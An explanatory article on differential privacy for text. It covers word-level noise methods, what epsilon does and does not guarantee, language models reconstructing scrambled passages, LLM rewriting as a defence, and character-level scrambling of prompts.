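A widely used version comes from researchers at Amazon. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) describes software that represents each word by a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, adds random noise to those numbers, and outputs the word whose numbers are closest to the result. "Soup" might become "broth" or stay as it is, but would rarely become "parliament". This method adds noise to the text itself, whereas the method for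 the synthetic medical records added it while a model was training.

### What epsilon limits

Let $\Pr(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the software turns the word $x$ into the word $y$. For any two words $x$ and $x'$ that somebody might have written, and any output $y$, the method guarantees that

$$\frac{\Pr(y\mid x)}{\Pr(y\mid x')}\le e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two words' lists of numbers. The left side measures how strongly the output favours one candidate over the other. At ε = 8 and a distance of 1, the limit is $e^8$, or about 2,981. A reader who at first thought $x'$ a thousand times as likely as $x$ could therefore end up thinking $x$ about three times as likely as $x'$. Most outputs would shift the odds by less, but a limit this high rules out very little. At ε = 1 it would be 2.7.

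Ordinary local differential privacy uses a distance of 1 for every pair of words. Feyisetan and colleagues found this impractical because every word would need a real chance of turning into any other, and the meaning would be lost. They borrowed a looser rule from location privacy, which lets a phone report a nearby place but almost never one on the other side of the planet. Under this rule, similar words are hard to tell apart, but very different words may be easy to distinguish. At ε = 8, the limit is 2.2 for two words at a distance of 0.1 and almost nine million at a distance of 2.

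The same ε can also mean different amounts of noise. If $n$ numbers represent each word, the noise has an average length of $n/\varepsilon$. At ε = 8, the average is 6.25 with 50 numbers per word and 37.5 with 300, so results from two experiments are hard to compare by ε alone.

### A sentence about soup

Suppose somebody writes:

> Grandma dropped her glasses in the soup and fished them out with a ladle.

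The software might turn this invented sentence into:

> auntie dropped his spectacles under the broth whereas trout them out with another spoon

Nine of the 14 words have changed. A reader who knows how the software works might guess:

> Auntie dropped her glasses in the soup and fished them out with a spoon.

This restores seven of the nine words, enough for the reader to recover the story. The relative and the utensil are still wrong, because nothing else in the sentence indicates a grandmother rather than an aunt.

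"Trout" is the most instructive word. By itself, it suggests that the original was another fish. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, derived the best possible guess for an attacker who also uses the surrounding words:

$$\hat x=\arg\max_{x'}\;\Pr(y\mid x')\,\Pr(x')\,\Pr(c\mid x',y)$$

The first factor is how often the software turns the candidate $x'$ into the visible word $y$. The second is how common the candidate is, and the third is how well it fits the other scrambled words, $c$. Suppose the software produces "trout" from "salmon" eight times as often as from "fished", and the two candidates are equally common. If the words "them out with" make "fished" a thousand times as plausible as "salmon", then "fished" is 125 times as likely as "salmon" overall.

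The software randomises each word separately, but the words in a sentence depend on each other, so each one carries evidence about its neighbours. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, recall an older example of the same problem. Ten relatives live together, and either all or none of them are susceptible to a disease. Each is asked about it and gives a randomised answer. If one answer can shift the odds by a factor of 3, ten answers can shift them by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, so the reader learns whether the family is susceptible.

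The formal limit grows in the same way, because the distances between corresponding words add up over a whole text. If two possible messages differ in ten words, each at a distance of 1, the limit at ε = 8 is $e^{80}$, a number with 35 digits.

Attackers sometimes gain little from context. Tong and colleagues attacked film reviews in which the software had picked replacements from short lists of similar words at ε = 4. Their attack restored 50.3% of the sensitive words. When they limited it to one candidate per word, so that context could not affect the choice, it still restored 47.0%. Most of its success there came from knowing the replacement odds and the common words. Against another method at ε = 2, however, their estimate of the best possible success rate was about 30% higher with context than without it.

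### Wikipedia passages restored by chat models

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, tested whether chat models could restore scrambled text. They used the Amazon method, with 50 numbers per word, to scramble 284 Wikipedia passages about events. They then told each model that it might have seen the original text and asked it to reconstruct that text. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of the time. It counts only names, places, dates and similar details that the scrambling had removed.

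| ε | Passages with at least one detail recovered | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.0% | 56.4% |
| 8 | 77.1% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 1.0% |

The team's headline figure of 94% comes from the first column of results, which counts a passage as a success if the model recovers even one detail. If a passage had five hidden details and the model had a 27% chance of recovering each one independently, it would recover at least one 79% of the time. At ε = 8, only 29.6% of the details the model added were correct, and an attacker without the original couldn't tell which.

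What the models memorized in training explains some of these recoveries better than context does. In a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, the scrambling had turned "59th" into "31st" and the song title "Only Teardrops" into "episode three-inch", but left the words "eurovision" and "2014" intact. GPT-4 restored the number and the title. Claude 3 Opus added the names of the three presenters, which were not in the original passage.

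Language models would have memorized less text from private emails. The closest test used emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and smaller models that the team had fine-tuned on pairs of scrambled and original text. At ε = 8, the best of these models recovered 7.2% of the hidden details. They were much weaker than Claude, so the lower figure doesn't measure how much of Claude's success came from memorization. Pang and colleagues couldn't determine this either, because the model developers had not published their training data.

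### Why the guarantee still holds

These reconstructions are consistent with differential privacy. If the scrambled text satisfies the inequality, so does anything computed from it without access to the original. This is called the post-processing property, and it covers a language model's reconstruction, even a correct one. The inequality limits how far the scrambled text can shift a reader's beliefs, but not what the reader already knows about Eurovision.

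Feyisetan and colleagues assumed that each user submits one word. They said they did not seek to extend the protection to a user's combined data, and they did not claim the guarantees of classical differential privacy. By 2022, however, most proposed methods for anonymising text added noise word by word, according to *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022). Someone who took ε = 8 as protection for a whole email was mistaking a loose limit on single words for a limit on the message. The limit for the message is also mathematically valid, but it is a 35-digit number, so it guarantees almost no privacy.

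### Rewriting as a defence

Because of the post-processing property, data holders can also have a language model tidy the scrambled text before releasing it without weakening the privacy guarantee. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) found in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* that this can make the text more readable and more private.

They tested an attack in which the attacker knows the scrambling method and its ε, scrambles three similar texts, and shows a model each original with its scrambled version before asking it to restore the target. They tried the attack on Yelp reviews, mental health forum posts and Enron emails, using four scrambling methods.

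They also gave every text in a collection the same total ε, which earlier work had not done. For the Enron emails, they calculated this total by multiplying a base value per word by the average length of 77 words. A base of 20 gives each email a total of 1,541, so an email of 154 words gets about 10 per word and one of 38 words gets about 40. Long emails therefore become much more garbled than short ones.

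The study measures how close the text's meaning is to the original, how fluent the text is, and how often a classifier can identify the author. It does not report how many words the models recovered. One classifier was trained on ordinary text and another on text treated the same way as the target. The table shows results for the Amazon method before and after GPT-4o mini rewrote the text. On untreated text, the classifier identified the author of 95.0% of the Yelp reviews and 38.0% of the emails.

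| Texts and base ε | Similarity to original | Author identified, trained on ordinary text | Author identified, trained on treated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 20.2% → 11.3% | 73.5% → 25.6% |
| Yelp, 10 | 0.45 → 0.53 | 34.1% → 32.1% | 76.0% → 50.6% |
| Yelp, 20 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 55.9% → 52.5% | 84.0% → 76.5% |
| Enron, 1 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 7.0% → 9.9% | 20.9% → 12.7% |
| Enron, 20 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 14.7% → 29.5% | 33.3% → 31.2% |

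Rewriting helps privacy most when the noise is heavy, because few true clues are left and the model builds a fluent story from false ones. After scrambling at a base of 1, an email planning a birthday weekend became an account of football fans and a party with prosciutto. At a base of 20, the scrambling left the names of the destination and three friends in place, so they leaked into the rewritten version without any reconstruction.

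The result also depends on how the attacker's classifier was trained. Scrambled text seems to have regular patterns that a classifier can learn by training on similar text, and rewriting probably removes many of them. But a classifier trained only on ordinary English does poorly on scrambled emails, and rewriting makes them easier for it to classify, which is why its success on Enron doubled at a base of 20.

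That doubling is a weaker argument against rewriting than it seems, because anyone who gets the scrambled emails can run them through GPT-4o mini themselves and gains nothing new from the data holder's rewriting. But the rewriting can protect people only if the data holder keeps the scrambled version private.

Rewriting can clearly undo some of the protection when the noise is light. A different scrambling method, 1-Diffractor, changed the Yelp reviews less. Even at 1-Diffractor's strictest setting, rewriting raised the similarity to the originals from 0.51 to 0.65, and the classifier trained on ordinary text identified 59.1% of the authors, up from 46.9%. The effect also depends on which model does the rewriting. On the Yelp reviews with the heaviest noise, Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly raised that classifier's success rate, whereas GPT-4o mini nearly halved it.

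More fluent text is not necessarily more useful. For the forum posts at a base of 1, a program that sorted them by type of problem was right 63.4% of the time after scrambling and only 53.5% after rewriting. On Yelp, Meisenbacher and colleagues report that rewriting improved the balance between privacy and usefulness, which they calculate as

$$\text{trade-off}=\frac{\text{usefulness after}}{\text{usefulness before}}-\frac{\text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}}$$

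At a base of 1, the score for the attacker trained on treated text rose from 0.20 to 0.70. Usefulness is measured by how well a program can tell positive reviews from negative ones, and nearly all the reviews are positive. The paper describes a correction for this imbalance, but the published 0.70 matches the uncorrected calculation, $92.7/95.68-25.6/95.03$. With the correction, the score would be roughly −0.27, because a program that labeled every review positive would do about as well as the one trained on the rewritten reviews. Privacy did improve, but the rewritten reviews had lost almost all the information about whether the customer was happy.

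The team recommends scrambling at a fairly low ε, testing several models and releasing the best rewritten version. The post-processing property doesn't cover a choice of model that depends on the private originals, so choosing with public texts would be safer. The three example pairs in the prompt should be public too. All the collections in the study were already public, and the models may have been trained on them, so the results could differ for private texts.

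### Scrambling letters instead of words

Some newer work tries to allocate ε more carefully. *STAMP* (2026) sets it separately for each token, and *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) looks for the best way to divide a fixed total ε among the parts of a text.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues rely on reconstruction instead of trying to prevent it. Their software replaces individual characters at random before a prompt leaves the user's computer, and the chat model repairs what it can. Most people can read "Pje2\$e c4pq a d&ctBr" as "Please call a doctor". A rare surname gives far fewer clues. In the team's example, "Ch%r\$y" stands for Chervy, but it could also be Cherry, Charly or Sherry.

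With 94 possible characters, the chance that the software leaves one unchanged is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{93+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The table compares this with how many words GPT-4o mini restored in a collection of medical records. Sensitive words are those in names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers.

| ε per character | Characters unchanged | Other words restored | Sensitive words restored |
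|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 97% | 95.4% | 85.3% |

At ε = 5, the software leaves a six-letter word unchanged about 5% of the time, so the model restored hardly more sensitive words than the software had left intact. The model was far better at restoring ordinary words, which is what the method needs. At ε = 8, most of the sensitive words are readable because the software barely changed them.

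The team recommends ε = 5.5 for GPT-4o mini. That setting still reveals more than a sixth of the sensitive words, and the records contain 22 identifiers on average, so a typical record would probably reveal several of them. Full names were recovered less often than single names, and streets less often than cities. The team advises choosing ε by testing against a strong model, but both models in its experiment were small ones from 2024, so anyone using the method now should repeat the test with a stronger one.

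A reader with a list of candidates would also do better than these figures suggest. A hospital employee who sees "Ch%r\$y" and has the patient list may find only one name that fits.
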